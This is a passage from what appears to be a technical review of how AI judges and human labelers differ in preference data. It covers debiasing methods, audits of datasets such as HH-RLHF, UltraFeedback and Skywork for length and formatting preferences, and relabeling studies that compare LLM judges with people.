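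Two further tests used real disagreements between models. In the dialogue test, a small Qwen model stood in for the AI judge and a larger one for the human, and their labels agreed on 62% of pairs. DDPO raised the win rate from 72.3% to 79.1%. Using all the larger model's labels gave 83.7%, so DDPO closed about 60% of the gap. In the summary test, the two models' labels agreed on 78% of pairs. DIPO raised the win rate only from 77.6% to 79.0%, closing about a fifth of the gap to the 84.3% reached with all the human stand-in's labels. The disagreements presumably included some differences of taste, but Xia and colleagues didn't measure length, lists or any other surface feature. No person supplied labels in either test, and the model that stood in for the human also graded the results.

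*DeDPO* (2026) applies a similar method to image generators. It combines human labels with cheap synthetic ones and reports results that match or exceed those from human labels alone.

### Where the assumptions may fail

The human-labeled pairs have to contain the feature that needs correcting. If people labeled pairs from an older model that rarely wrote lists, their labels provide almost no evidence of how the judge and people differ on lists, and reweighting can't supply the missing comparisons. This problem is likely to grow during training, as the policy moves toward responses the judge rates highly. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) raises the related concern that, in evaluation, a correction calibrated with human labels may not hold equally well for different models.

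The weights are also unstable for long texts. If one policy gives each token a 5% higher probability than another does, the ratio for a pair of 100-token responses is $1.05^{200}$, or about 17,000. A few pairs could then dominate the correction. Clipping the weights prevents this but brings back some of the bias. Xia and colleagues drew the human-labeled pairs for their main DDPO experiments at random from the AI-labeled ones, so the true weights were all 1 and the experiments didn't test for this problem.

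The lower limit $\epsilon$ is unrealistic for similar reasons. A response of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 50%, has a total probability below one in $10^{30}$. The factor $1/\epsilon$ then makes the DDPO bound extremely large, so the bound can help identify which quantities matter but can't predict the size of the error. The assumption of a bounded reward also matters because the correction is linear in $u_i$. Without this assumption, a very flexible policy could keep lowering the objective by driving the score differences on a few disputed pairs toward minus infinity.

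Noise in human labels limits how small the disagreement rate $\nu$ can be. In the first illustration, people and the judge have identical tastes, but at equal quality their labels would still disagree on about 48% of pairs. A disagreement rate of 40%, like that between GPT-4 and the students who checked UltraFeedback, would make each human label worth 2.5 labels instead of ten, a much smaller but still useful saving.

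## What audits of released preference datasets show

The examples so far assumed that the labeler's taste was known. The easiest way to start estimating it from real labels is to use a preference dataset that a developer has already released. Anyone can download one and count how often the longer response won. These audits cover the data that developers train on, often thousands of pairs at a time. However, the auditor can't control how the responses in each pair differ, so a longer response may have won because it was better.

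### How often the longer response wins

Hauptvogel, Ostendorff and colleagues (2024) tested whether simple rules could replace a labeler in *Reward Modeling with Weak Supervision for Language Models*. One rule picked the longer response, another the response containing more numbers, and a third the response that was harder to read by a standard readability formula. A rule could abstain, for example when both responses scored the same. The table gives the paper's figures for how often each rule agreed with the dataset's label when it didn't abstain. It covers two versions of UltraFeedback and two human-labeled datasets: HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of dialogues labeled for helpfulness and harmlessness, and MT-Bench, whose labels come mostly from graduate students.

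| Dataset | Labeler | Longer response won | Response with more numbers won | Harder-to-read response won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers | 52.4% | 53.3% | 52.7% |
| MT-Bench | Mostly graduate students | 70.0% | 63.5% | 60.5% |
| UltraFeedback, original overall scores | GPT-4 | 57.0% | 61.4% | 55.3% |
| UltraFeedback, recalculated scores | GPT-4 | 67.4% | 71.7% | 57.8% |

The two human-labeled datasets differ from each other by almost 18 points on length. That is more than either of them differs from either version of UltraFeedback. Someone who compared GPT-4 only with HH-RLHF would conclude that GPT-4 likes length much more than people do, and someone who compared it only with MT-Bench would conclude that it likes length about as much or a little less. (The MT-Bench sample has only about 900 pairs, so its 70% has a margin of error of about 3 points.)

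Of these counts, the column on numbers comes closest to measuring formatting, because numbered lists contain numerals. It is still a poor measure, because numbers can also give useful facts. The rule could decide only 7% of pairs in HH-RLHF, compared with 51% to 63% in the other datasets.

Much of the gap between HH-RLHF and MT-Bench probably comes from differences in which models wrote the responses. Both responses in an HH-RLHF pair come from models of the same family. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, compared the embeddings (lists of numbers representing a text's meaning) of the two responses in each pair and found many more near-matches in HH-RLHF than in UltraFeedback. The MT-Bench responses came from six models of varying ability, including GPT-4, so the better response may often have been the longer one.

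Label noise may also play a part, since it brings win rates closer to 50%, as similarity within pairs does. When Shen and colleagues flipped labels at random, the predictions of reward models trained on HH-RLHF moved toward 50% sooner than those of models trained on most other datasets. The researchers suspect that the HH-RLHF labels were noisier to begin with.

*Peering Through Preferences* (2023) found no discernible difference in average length between preferred and rejected responses, whether people or an AI ranked them. Ratings of single responses didn't rise with length either. According to the paper, this doesn't show that people are indifferent to length in general.

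The rule for choosing pairs also changes the count. In the Magpie datasets, for example, Llama models wrote both the prompts and the responses, and an existing reward model called ArmoRM scored five responses to each prompt. The highest- and lowest-scoring responses became the pair, as Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Skywork-Reward*. The two responses therefore differ more than usual in whatever ArmoRM scores highly.

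To see the size of the effect, suppose that a labeler's scores have a correlation of $\rho = 0.2$ with length and that both are normally distributed. If the winner leads by $D$ standard deviations in score, it is also the longer response with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\rho D}{\sqrt{2(1-\rho^2)}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Averaging over the possible values of $D$ gives these results for one unchanging labeler:

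| Rule for choosing the pair | Average lead $D$ | Longer response wins |
|---|---|---|
| Two random responses | 1.13 | 56% |
| Best of four against a random other (recalculated UltraFeedback) | 1.37 | 58% |
| Best against worst of four | 2.06 | 62% |
| Best against worst of five (Magpie) | 2.33 | 63% |

Even with the same labeler, a dataset built like Magpie could depart twice as far from 50% as a dataset of random pairs.

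### The scoring fault in UltraFeedback

The two UltraFeedback rows in the first table differ by 10 points on length, although GPT-4 labeled both. GPT-4 rated each response on four aspects and also gave it an overall score. In one paired version of the dataset, the winner is the response with the higher overall score. According to Hauptvogel and colleagues, the overall scores were inconsistent. Researchers at Argilla, a company that makes data-labeling tools, therefore built new pairs using the mean of the aspect ratings instead.

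This data error made GPT-4's preference for longer responses look weaker than its own ratings imply. If the faulty scores affected long and short responses alike, they acted as label noise. Random flips would have to affect about 30% of the labels to lower the figure from 67.4% to 57.0%. The actual errors may not have been random flips, though, and the two versions also have different losing responses in many pairs.

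Results from reward models trained on small samples of each version also suggest that the original labels were noisier. Hauptvogel and colleagues tested each model on held-out labels from its own version and report an F1 score, a measure of accuracy, of 71.6% for the recalculated version and 64.3% for the original. Some of the improvement may just reflect the recalculated labels' stronger link with length, which is easy for a reward model to learn. Anyone auditing UltraFeedback has to specify the version, because correcting the scores changed the apparent length preference by more than many of the differences found between labelers.

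### Finding features without choosing them first

With rules like these, the auditor has to decide in advance what to count. Movva and colleagues' method instead finds the features in the data. It first turns each response in a pair into an embedding of 1,536 numbers, then subtracts one embedding from the other. The result represents how the two responses differ, but in a form people can't interpret.

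A sparse autoencoder makes the differences between paired responses readable. This small neural network summarizes each difference with a few features, then tries to reconstruct the difference from them. Movva and colleagues allow 32 features per dataset, with only about four active in a typical pair. Because so few are active at a time, each feature tends to capture one recognizable contrast, such as plain text against Markdown, a simple notation for headings, lists and bold type. The feature's sign shows which response has more of the trait in question.

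GPT-5 then reads five pairs in which a feature is especially strong and describes what the pairs have in common. It does this five times with different examples. A smaller model applies each description to 300 other pairs, and Movva and colleagues keep the description that best matches the feature's actual values. They discard the feature if that match isn't statistically significant. Up to this point the method hasn't used any preference labels.

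The last step is a separate logistic regression for each feature:

$$\Pr(A \succ B) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta z + \gamma\,\Delta\ell)$$

Here $z$ is the feature's value for the pair, $\Delta\ell$ is the difference in word count, and $\alpha$ is a constant. The coefficient $\beta$ measures how well the feature predicts the label after controlling for length. Movva and colleagues convert $\beta$ into a change in win rate, which is easier to interpret. This change is response A's chance of winning when A has more of the feature minus its chance when B has more, with the difference in length held fixed.

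In Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models, Markdown formatting raises the win rate by 19 points. This is the difference between response A's win rate when A is the formatted response and when B is. The order of the responses is random, so the two rates should add up to about 100%. The formatted response therefore wins about 59.5% of the time and the plain one 40.5%. Adding 19 points to an even chance would wrongly give 69%. The table lists the changes that Movva and colleagues report for the features closest to length and formatting, along with the win rates calculated from them.

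| Dataset | Labeler | Feature | Change in win rate | Approximate win rate | Pairs with the feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Users | Markdown headings, lists and bold | +19 points | 59.5% | 45% |
| Community Alignment | Human annotators | Narrative prose instead of lists | −48 | 26% | 16% |
| PRISM | Human annotators | No lists or step-by-step instructions | +5 | 52.5% | 16% |
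| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers | Verbose, detailed response | +2 | 51% | 25% |
| Tulu 3 | AI | Structured instructions, such as lists or steps | +27 | 63.5% | 23% |
| Tulu 3 | AI | No Markdown | −13 | 43.5% | 13% |
| Tulu 3 | AI | Short, minimal response | −34 | 33% | 42% |

The Tulu 3 mixture is the preference data that the Allen Institute for AI released for its Tulu 3 models. Its AI labels favor formatting, as do the labels in some human-labeled datasets. The most closely matched features are the two for Markdown, which wins about 59.5% of the time with Arena users and 56.5% in Tulu 3, so these figures don't suggest that the AI labels favor Markdown more. Among the human-labeled datasets, lists beat prose about 74% of the time in Community Alignment and lose slightly in PRISM, with Tulu 3 falling between the two.

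The penalty for short responses in Tulu 3 is harder to interpret, because it remains after correcting for word count. The correction assumes that each extra word has the same effect on the log-odds. If labelers strongly dislike very short answers but care little about the difference between 400 and 500 words, the regression will attribute part of a length preference to the "short response" feature. Many of the short responses may also have been bad. The pool must contain some barely coherent responses, because coherent, fluent language is another Tulu 3 feature, with a change of +43 points.

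Average effects can also hide disagreement among annotators. In Community Alignment, annotators disagreed more about paragraphs versus lists than about any other feature. Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of them preferred paragraphs, despite the strong average preference for lists.

### How far the regression can be trusted

These figures may reflect differences in quality rather than surface preferences, because the regressions control for length but not quality. Movva and colleagues say they can't be sure the features cause people's choices. In Community Alignment, for example, responses that emphasized environmental sustainability had a win rate 34 points lower, even though 75% of the annotators described their politics as center or left-leaning. In the examples, sustainability had little to do with the question. One user asked what to wear to a formal event and got advice on renting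 or buying secondhand. The annotators probably rejected these responses because they answered the question poorly, rather than because they promoted environmentalism.

Conversely, if better models use more Markdown, a regression that controls only for length will overstate the effect of Markdown by including some of the effect of the models' quality. Movva and colleagues reduced one source of this confounding by removing, as far as they could, prompts with objectively correct answers, such as math and coding questions. Their results therefore don't cover the prompts where correctness should matter most, which make up a large part of some training sets.

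The features predict labels much better in some datasets than in others. Movva and colleagues measure this with AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher prediction to a random pair that A won than to a random pair that B won. Guessing gives 0.5. In Arena, the features reached 0.700, and a reward model fine-tuned on the labels reached 0.716. In HH-RLHF, the features reached only 0.587, and the reward model reached 0.789. So a few describable differences capture nearly all of the reward model's improvement over guessing in Arena, but less than a third of it in HH-RLHF.

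Noisy labels may not fully explain why HH-RLHF shows little preference for length. A reward model predicts those labels better than it predicts Arena's, so they must contain a good deal of consistent signal that has little to do with length or format. Many HH-RLHF pairs concern harmful requests, where the important question is whether the model should comply.

In Arena, the strongest feature was also about compliance. Refusing a request lowered a response's win rate by 31 points, and many of the refused requests were toxic. To test the effect on training, Movva and colleagues fitted a reward model to the Arena labels and ran it on the safety questions of a standard benchmark. It chose correctly 8.9% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing. After they reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, accuracy rose to 46.2%, with no measurable loss on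 the benchmark's other subjects. Refusal is a matter of substance, but the experiment shows how strongly a reward model can depend on a small set of labels biased in the same direction.

### Feedback Forensics

A second toolkit works from a list of traits that its designers chose, though it can also search for new ones. With Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, an AI annotator reads each pair and marks which response is more verbose, more polite, more confident and so on. The software then compares these marks with the preference labels and calculates a number called strength:

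$$\text{strength} = \kappa \times \text{relevance}$$

Relevance is the share of pairs in which the annotator marks one response as having more of the trait. Cohen's kappa, $\kappa$, measures how much the marks and the labels agree beyond chance. Findeis and colleagues set chance agreement at 50%, so $\kappa = 2a - 1$, where $a$ is the share of relevant pairs in which the response with more of the trait won. Kappa is therefore on the same scale as Movva and colleagues' change in win rate, but strength is smaller whenever the responses in some pairs don't differ in the trait.

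In a sample of 10,000 English conversations from Chatbot Arena, collected between June and August 2024, Findeis and colleagues found these strengths:

| Trait of the response | Strength |
|---|---|
| More structured formatting | 0.17 |
| More verbose | 0.16 |
| More factually correct | 0.11 |
| More examples | 0.10 |
| More confident statements | 0.10 |
| Acknowledges limits or uncertainty more | −0.05 |
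| More avoidant tone | −0.07 |
| More concise | −0.09 |

A strength of 0.17 for formatting means that the better-formatted response won at least 58.5% of the pairs in which formatting differed. The win rate would be 58.5% if formatting differed in every pair and 67% if it differed in half of them.

Arena users could produce the numbers in this table even if they cared much more about accuracy than about formatting. The strength value for accuracy falls if few pairs differ in accuracy, or if the AI annotator (Gemini 2.5 Flash in these experiments) can't tell which answer is more accurate. Formatting, by contrast, often differs and is easy to see.

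The two toolkits' results for Markdown in Arena can be compared roughly. Movva and colleagues found a 19-point change, and 45% of pairs had the feature. Multiplying these gives about 0.09 on the strength scale, or about half of the 0.17 that Findeis and colleagues found for formatting. Their analysis doesn't correct for length, so part of the 0.17 may reflect a preference for longer answers. The samples and the definitions of formatting also differ, so I wouldn't put much weight on the exact ratio.

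In PRISM, whose conversations concern controversial and value-laden topics, Findeis and colleagues found similar preferences for verbose, confident and factually correct responses. PRISM's annotators also preferred more polite and less casual language than Arena users did. They may appear to prefer verbose responses because they dislike short, unhelpful replies. The largest effect that Movva and colleagues report for PRISM, +44 points, is for giving an informative answer of several sentences instead of a refusal or a brief acknowledgment.

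### Who labeled the Skywork data

An audit can only compare human and AI labels if it knows which are which, and this is often less clear than it seems. The company Skywork AI assembled a collection of about 80,000 preference pairs from public sources and used it to train a reward model that led a popular leaderboard in October 2024. Liu and colleagues list who labeled each part:

| Part of the collection | Pairs | Share | Listed annotator | Average response, in tokens |
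|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magpie (four subsets) | 59,539 | 72.6% | ArmoRM | 240 to 670 |
| OffsetBias | 8,504 | 10.4% | GPT-4 | 222 |
| HelpSteer2 | 7,221 | 8.8% | People | 690 |
| WildGuardMix | 6,709 | 8.2% | People | 350 |

About 83% of the 81,973 pairs have AI labels, most of them from the reward model ArmoRM instead of an LLM judge. The collection therefore mostly reflects ArmoRM's scoring rather than human preferences.

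The human share is even smaller than the remaining 17%. WildGuardMix is a safety dataset with tags that mark each prompt as harmful or benign and each response as a refusal or an attempt to comply. Liu and colleagues turned these tags into preferences by choosing the refusal for harmful prompts and the compliant answer for benign ones. Nobody compared the two responses to pick the better one, so these labels can't contain an annotator's taste for length or lists, though the responses may still differ in length because refusals are often short. People's judgments of the responses decided the winner only in HelpSteer2, which has under 9% of the pairs. Its annotators rated each response on five attributes, and the response with the higher helpfulness rating won.

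OffsetBias is a preference dataset designed to counter surface preferences, such as the tendency to favor longer responses. Its losing responses look well written but contain specific errors, so its AI labels should train a reward model to favor substance over polish. Pooling all AI labels as if they carried the same bias would hide this effect.

ArmoRM's labels reflect the preferences it learned from its training data. If that data included GPT-4's ratings, from UltraFeedback for example, then much of the Skywork collection would indirectly reflect GPT-4's preferences. Liu and colleagues noticed that ArmoRM often rated responses from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters above those from models with 70 billion. They suspected a bias in ArmoRM, so before choosing which pairs to keep, they lowered the scores of the smallest model's responses by 0.1 and those of one larger model by 0.05.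 The adjustment affected which pairs they kept but not the labels, because both responses in a Magpie pair come from the same model.

Datasets other than Skywork also contain AI labels. Liu and colleagues describe an earlier collection of about 700,000 pairs, assembled by Dong and colleagues, in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 supplied more than half of the annotations. Movva and colleagues cover seven datasets in a paper whose title refers to human feedback, but one of them, the Tulu 3 mixture, was labeled by AI. Their figures for Tulu 3 are still useful, but they describe an AI labeler's choices.

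### Checking labels with another model

Some auditors check whether the labels are right rather than which features they favor. *When Data is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) used a reward model called FsfairX to score both responses in every pair of five public datasets. In four of them (the Tulu 3 data, UltraFeedback, HelpSteer and a mixture called ORPO), FsfairX gave the preferred response the higher score in only 70% to 80% of pairs. The rate was higher for a dataset of programming tasks, where a missing feature or a syntax error makes the worse answer easier to spot.

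Djuhera and colleagues conclude that wrongly ordered pairs are common and harm training. They combined the comparison with FsfairX and ratings of prompt quality to build a filtered mixture. It was 30% smaller than the Tulu 3 data and gave better results on key benchmarks, which is decent evidence that the filter removed some bad pairs. It doesn't mean that 20% to 30% of the labels are wrong, because FsfairX makes mistakes too. If the labels and FsfairX were each right about 85% of pairs and made their mistakes independently, they would disagree on about 25% of pairs, but only about 15% of the labels would be wrong.

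The check also can't detect a bias that the labeler and FsfairX share. If GPT-4 and FsfairX both overrate long answers, they will agree on the pairs they mislabel because of length, and those labels will pass. This is a real possibility because FsfairX comes from Dong and colleagues, whose large collection relied heavily on GPT labels. The human-labeled HelpSteer and the GPT-4-labeled UltraFeedback had similar agreement rates, but this is weak evidence on whether people and GPT-4 favor the same features.

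### Different labelers, different prompts

Human-labeled and AI-labeled datasets also contain different kinds of prompts. Djuhera and colleagues used a language model to sort the prompts by task. Requests for information made up 51% of HelpSteer and 49% of UltraFeedback, but only 38% of the Tulu 3 data, where another 17% were math. Math made up half of the pairs in the Magpie part of the Skywork collection. *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a newer dataset of more than 40,000 human-annotated samples, adds science, coding and multilingual tasks. A numbered list may improve a set of instructions but make a short factual answer worse, so a labeler with fixed tastes could appear to like lists in one dataset and dislike them in another.

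An auditor could reweight the datasets to have the same mix of tasks, but the response pools would still differ. To separate the labelers' preferences from these differences in the data, people and an AI judge would have to label the same pairs.

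## What happens when people and AI judges label the same pairs

In a relabeling study, people and an AI judge label the same response pairs, so only the labels can differ. If longer responses in the pool tend to be better, that is true for both labelers. The difference between the two sets of labels therefore directly estimates the judge's bias relative to people.

That difference can also come from accuracy rather than taste. Suppose the longer response is better in 70% of pairs and length itself doesn't affect either labeler's choice. If people pick the better response 65% of the time and the judge does so 80% of the time, people will pick the longer one in 56% of pairs and the judge in 62%. The judge's greater accuracy would then add 6 points to the share of pairs in the training data where the longer response is preferred.

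### GPT-4 on blog posts and dialogues

Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023), in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, made one of the first such comparisons for length. Their first experiment used only GPT-4's labels. Vicuna-7B, a small open model, wrote 100 answers to each of three creative prompts, which asked for a blog post about a trip to Hawaii, an email to a professor and a blog post comparing smartphones. GPT-4 compared pairs of answers to the same prompt twice, once in each order, and the result counted as a draw unless the two verdicts matched. GPT-4 tended to choose the longer answer, almost always when the difference in length was large. With the smartphone prompt, its verdicts varied a lot when the difference was small.

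Vicuna's longer answers may have been better, so Saito and colleagues turned to HH-RLHF, where crowdworkers had already chosen between responses, and asked GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 which assistant was more helpful. The judges usually agreed with people who had chosen the longer response, but they often picked the longer response even when people had chosen the shorter one.

The paper summarizes this asymmetry in one number:

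$$B = P(\text{judge disagrees} \mid \text{person chose shorter}) - P(\text{judge disagrees} \mid \text{person chose longer})$$

For example, suppose people choose the longer response in 100 pairs and the shorter response in another 100. If the judge agrees with them on 80 of the first group and 50 of the second, its disagreement rates are 20% and 50%, and $B = 0.50 - 0.20 = 0.30$. On the real data, $B$ was 0.328 for GPT-4 and 0.428 for GPT-3.5.

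### What the formula measures

If there are no ties, a judge that disagrees with a person who chose the shorter response must have chosen the longer one. $B$ is therefore the sum of the judge's rates of choosing the longer response in the two groups, minus 1. The average of these two rates is about 66% for GPT-4 and about 71% for GPT-3.5.

Nothing in this calculation subtracts the human preference for length, so a judge with exactly the same tastes as people can get a positive score. Suppose people choose the longer response in a share $q$ of pairs, and two people disagree on a share $d$. If a second person took the judge's place, the score would be

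$$B_{\text{person}} = \frac{d\,(2q-1)}{2q(1-q)}$$

Hauptvogel and colleagues found that the longer response won 52.4% of the time in HH-RLHF. If two people disagree on about 40% of pairs, a second person labeling the same pairs would score only about 0.04 for length bias. GPT-4 scored 0.328, so it favored length more than the crowdworkers did on this dataset.

The human baseline would be very different on MT-Bench. The longer response won 70% of the time there, and people agree with each other on about 65% of pairs, according to *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026). A second person's $B$ would then be about 0.33, the same as GPT-4's on HH-RLHF. Values of $B$ from different datasets therefore aren't comparable unless they come with a human baseline. Saito and colleagues also point out that the formula treats a response that is one word longer the same as one that is twice as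 long.

The instructions may also have contributed to the gap. Some HH-RLHF labels record which response was less harmful, and the less harmful response is often a short refusal. If the sample included such pairs, judges asked about helpfulness would have had good reason to pick the longer response.

### A study that found no length difference

*Peering Through Preferences*, by Bansal, Dang and Grover, found no discernible length difference for either people or an AI labeler. Alpaca-7B wrote five responses of at most 128 tokens to each of about 5,200 instructions. GPT-3.5 ranked 46,500 pairs, each in both orders, and people ranked a much smaller sample.

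The choice of judge can't easily explain why the two studies differ. GPT-3.5 showed no length difference here but had the higher score in Saito and colleagues' data. (The two teams may have used different versions of GPT-3.5.)

The range of lengths is a better explanation. A cap of 128 tokens, or roughly 95 words, leaves little room for responses to differ in length. Saito and colleagues chose creative prompts partly because Vicuna's answers to other kinds of prompt varied too little in length. The average is also a weak test, because even a real preference for length barely changes the winners' average length when the responses are almost equally long. Still, HH-RLHF's helpfulness responses are short too, at 95 tokens on average, so the cap may not be the full explanation.

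The tasks also differed. Some of Bansal and colleagues' instructions came from collections of language-processing tasks, which often have a definite answer, and they asked GPT-3.5 to consider accuracy, coherence and harmlessness. A request for a travel blog has no correct answer, so the judge has to rely on something else, possibly length, which is easy to notice.

The response pool matters for the human labels too, as the audits suggested. Mukherjee and Sitaram tested how well a classifier given only the responses' lengths could predict which response people chose. Its accuracy was 62% on MT-Bench and 59% on Chatbot Arena, but 49% on HH-RLHF, no better than guessing.

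Short responses and different tasks together probably account for most of the disagreement. Settling this would require running one judge on both pools with the same instructions and statistics.

### AlpacaFarm and the noise in human labels

In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) tried to make AI labels behave like human ones so that researchers could test training methods cheaply. They hired 16 crowdworkers and built 13 simulated annotators by using different prompts with GPT-4, ChatGPT and an older OpenAI model. Both groups chose between outputs of the same fine-tuned model.

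| Share of choices | Crowdworkers | Simulated annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Longer output | 62% | 64% |
| Output containing a list | 69% | 63% |

The two groups favored long outputs about equally, and the crowdworkers favored lists more than the AI annotators did. This is good evidence that AI labels don't always favor surface features more than human labels do. It is weaker evidence about ordinary LLM judges, because Dubois and colleagues designed the AI pool to resemble people. They told one of the GPT-4 annotators to prefer long outputs and another to prefer short ones.

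It was harder to match the crowdworkers' noise, which Dubois and colleagues measured by comparing one label with the majority of three others from the same source. A person's label differed from the majority 35% of the time, but a label from a single GPT-4 prompt differed only 10% of the time. Using all 13 AI annotators raised the AI figure to 26%. For training, Dubois and colleagues also flipped a quarter of the labels at random, which raised it to 43%.

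AlpacaFarm added noise to GPT-4's preference labels because the original labels were misleadingly easy to learn from. With human labels, policies got better and then worse as training raised their reward-model scores. That decline didn't appear with labels from a single GPT-4 prompt.

Like any label noise, the flips also make surface preferences look weaker. If the pool chooses the longer output 64% of the time before the flips, the training labels favor it only 57% of the time.

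### MultiPref and the question of which people

MultiPref, a preference dataset from 2024, has 10,461 pairs of responses from six models. Each pair has four human labels, two from ordinary crowdworkers and two from screened experts. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports that 189 people labeled about 225 examples each, and that their education helped determine who counted as an expert. Researchers have trained reward models on mixtures of MultiPref's human labels and AI labels.

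GPT-4-Turbo labeled the same pairs, which let Findeis and colleagues compare all five sets of labels using their strength measure:

| Trait of the response | Experts | Non-experts | GPT-4-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| More verbose | 0.30 and 0.32 | 0.37 and 0.37 | 0.38 |
| More structured formatting | 0.22 and 0.23 | 0.25 and 0.26 | 0.29 |
| More formal language | 0.10 and 0.11 | 0.12 and 0.13 | 0.17 |

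On verbosity, GPT-4-Turbo is indistinguishable from the non-experts, but it is about 0.07 above the experts, and the non-experts are about 0.06 above the experts. So whether AI labels favor verbose responses more than human labels do depends on which people supply the human labels. The differences aren't large. If one response were more verbose in every pair, the more verbose response would win 69% of the time with GPT-4-Turbo, 68.5% with non-experts and about 65.5% with experts.

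Noise could account for some of these differences. If GPT-4-Turbo had the same preferences as the experts but labeled more consistently, all its preference strengths should exceed theirs by about the same factor. The factors are 1.2 for verbosity, 1.3 for formatting and 1.6 for formal language. The first two are close enough that noise could plausibly explain them. The third suggests that GPT-4-Turbo has an additional preference for formal language, though the experts' figures for that trait are small enough that rounding affects the factor.

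*Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) builds a similar separation into a statistical model. The model treats the judge's score for a response as a multiple of the human score plus a weighted sum of features such as length. The multiple describes how strongly the judge's score responds to what people value, and the weights describe how much each feature shifts the score beyond that.

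### Whose choices current judges match

*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026), a more recent reanalysis of MultiPref, tests whether AI judges agree more with experts or with crowdworkers. It first measures how often the human labels differ. With ties allowed, the two experts gave different labels on 50.1% of pairs. On the 2,885 pairs where the experts agreed with each other and the crowdworkers agreed with each other, the two groups still gave different labels 23.6% of the time and picked opposite winners 9.2% of the time.

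Jha then ran three open-weight judges from 2026, two Qwen models from Alibaba and a Gemma model from Google, on samples of 2,500 pairs. On pairs where a judge gave the same verdict whichever response came first, all three agreed more with the crowd than with the experts, by 6.9, 5.2 and 3.7 percentage points. On all sampled pairs, the differences were 2 to 4 points, and two of the three could be due to chance.

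This pattern fits GPT-4-Turbo's crowd-like preference for verbose responses, but Jha didn't measure length or formatting, so the link is a guess. Jha expected noise to explain the lean toward the crowd but dropped the idea because the judges whose verdicts changed least with response order showed the smallest lean. Another possible explanation, which Jha hasn't tested, is that the models learned crowdworkers' preferences because developers trained them on crowdworkers' labels.

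### Has the gap narrowed?

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges, including early-2026 models such as Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On MT-Bench's human-labeled pairs, the correlation between the two responses' difference in length and the judge's verdict was below 0.011 for every judge. They conclude that length bias has fallen substantially over the past two generations of models, but warn against generalizing beyond their prompt and measure.

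These correlations look too small to be right. People chose the longer response in between 62% and 70% of MT-Bench pairs, according to Mukherjee and Sitaram's classifier and Hauptvogel and colleagues' count. The 21 judges picked the same winner as people in 79% to 85% of pairs where people had a preference. If the judges' disagreements with people were unrelated to length, they would choose the longer response about 57% to 64% of the time. That should give a correlation of 0.1 or more, about ten times the largest value in the paper. A correlation near zero would require most of the disagreements to favor the shorter response, which would mean the judges were biased toward shorter responses relative to people.

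A calculation error could also produce values near zero. The audit presented each pair in both orders, and any preference for length would cancel out if the swapped verdicts were matched with unswapped length differences. All 21 values are smaller than the sampling error of about 0.02 expected from the benchmark's 2,391 pairs, which is consistent with this kind of error. This is only a suspicion, but until someone recalculates the values, they are weak evidence that judges no longer favor length.

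Other results in the same paper are more informative. The table gives Cohen's kappa for three of the judges:

| Judge | Released | Kappa with human preferences (MT-Bench) | Kappa with objective correctness (JudgeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.451 | 0.309 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 0.451 | 0.487 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 0.457 | 0.606 |

Over nearly two years, OpenAI's models became much better at identifying correct answers but hardly any better at predicting which response people had preferred. Noise in the human labels may limit how high the MT-Bench figures can go. Norman and colleagues turned off the models' built-in reasoning, so the results may understate what the newest judges can do.

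Open-weight judges can still be misled by how an answer looks. Mukherjee and Sitaram tested 50 of them on the adversarial part of LLMBar, where the benchmark's designers made the better answer look worse. Averaged over both orders of the answers, the judges agreed with the human labels only 45.6% of the time, while always choosing the shorter answer would have matched them 80% of the time. The judges' median accuracy on LLMBar's easy pairs was 89%, so a general inability to judge doesn't explain the low score. The adversarial part is a stress test, though, and in ordinary pairs the better answer rarely looks worse so consistently. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that length bias differs between model families, so a correction that works for one company's judge may not work for another's.

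Ordinary agreement rates don't necessarily show whether a length bias has been removed. In a further experiment, Mukherjee and Sitaram removed a pattern in the judges' internal activations that tracked length. Their measure of length bias dropped from 0.41 to −0.11, but the judges' agreement with human labels didn't change.

There is strong evidence that AI judges have become better at recognizing correct answers, but weaker evidence that their surface preferences have moved closer to people's. Nobody seems to have repeated Saito and colleagues' comparison with the leading judges of 2026, though doing so would take few resources.

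### Consistent judges can still differ from people

AI judges usually agree with one another more than people do. They may agree because they share the same biases, so agreement alone doesn't show that their labels are good. In AlpacaFarm, an early example, GPT-4's labels were much less noisy than people's, yet the majority of four GPT-4 labels differed from the majority of four human labels on 33% of pairs. Some of these differences must come from human noise, since four people are too few to remove it all, but GPT-4's own noise can explain very little of the 33%.

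A judge can be biased and still give nearly the same answers every time. In Norman and colleagues' tests, Qwen 3 8B had a test-retest reliability of 0.992, the highest of any judge, while favoring one position in the pair by 19 percentage points. Changes that shouldn't matter can still alter the verdicts of consistent judges. When Jha reversed the order of the responses, the three judges switched winners on 24% to 45% of pairs. When the output format changed from a structured object to a single character, one judge gave the same verdict on only 47% of pairs.

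Consistency also depends on the kind of feedback. Bansal and colleagues collected both ratings of single responses and rankings of pairs. The ratings and rankings conflicted in 58% of comparisons for people and 59.4% for GPT-3.5, so the AI labeler was no more consistent than the human ones on this test.

*Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025) compares agreement among people with agreement among models on 720 HH-RLHF pairs. Two graduate students from a pool of 33 labeled each pair, and kappa between students was about 0.40. The AI label was whichever response was more predictable to the model, and kappa between models was above 0.8 in most cases. Most of these comparisons were between two versions of the same model, which makes high agreement less impressive, but two unrelated models, from Meta and Mistral, still reached at least 0.75. Agreement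 between models and people was moderate, and lower than agreement among people. The models had at most 8 billion parameters, and larger ones came closer to the human labels.

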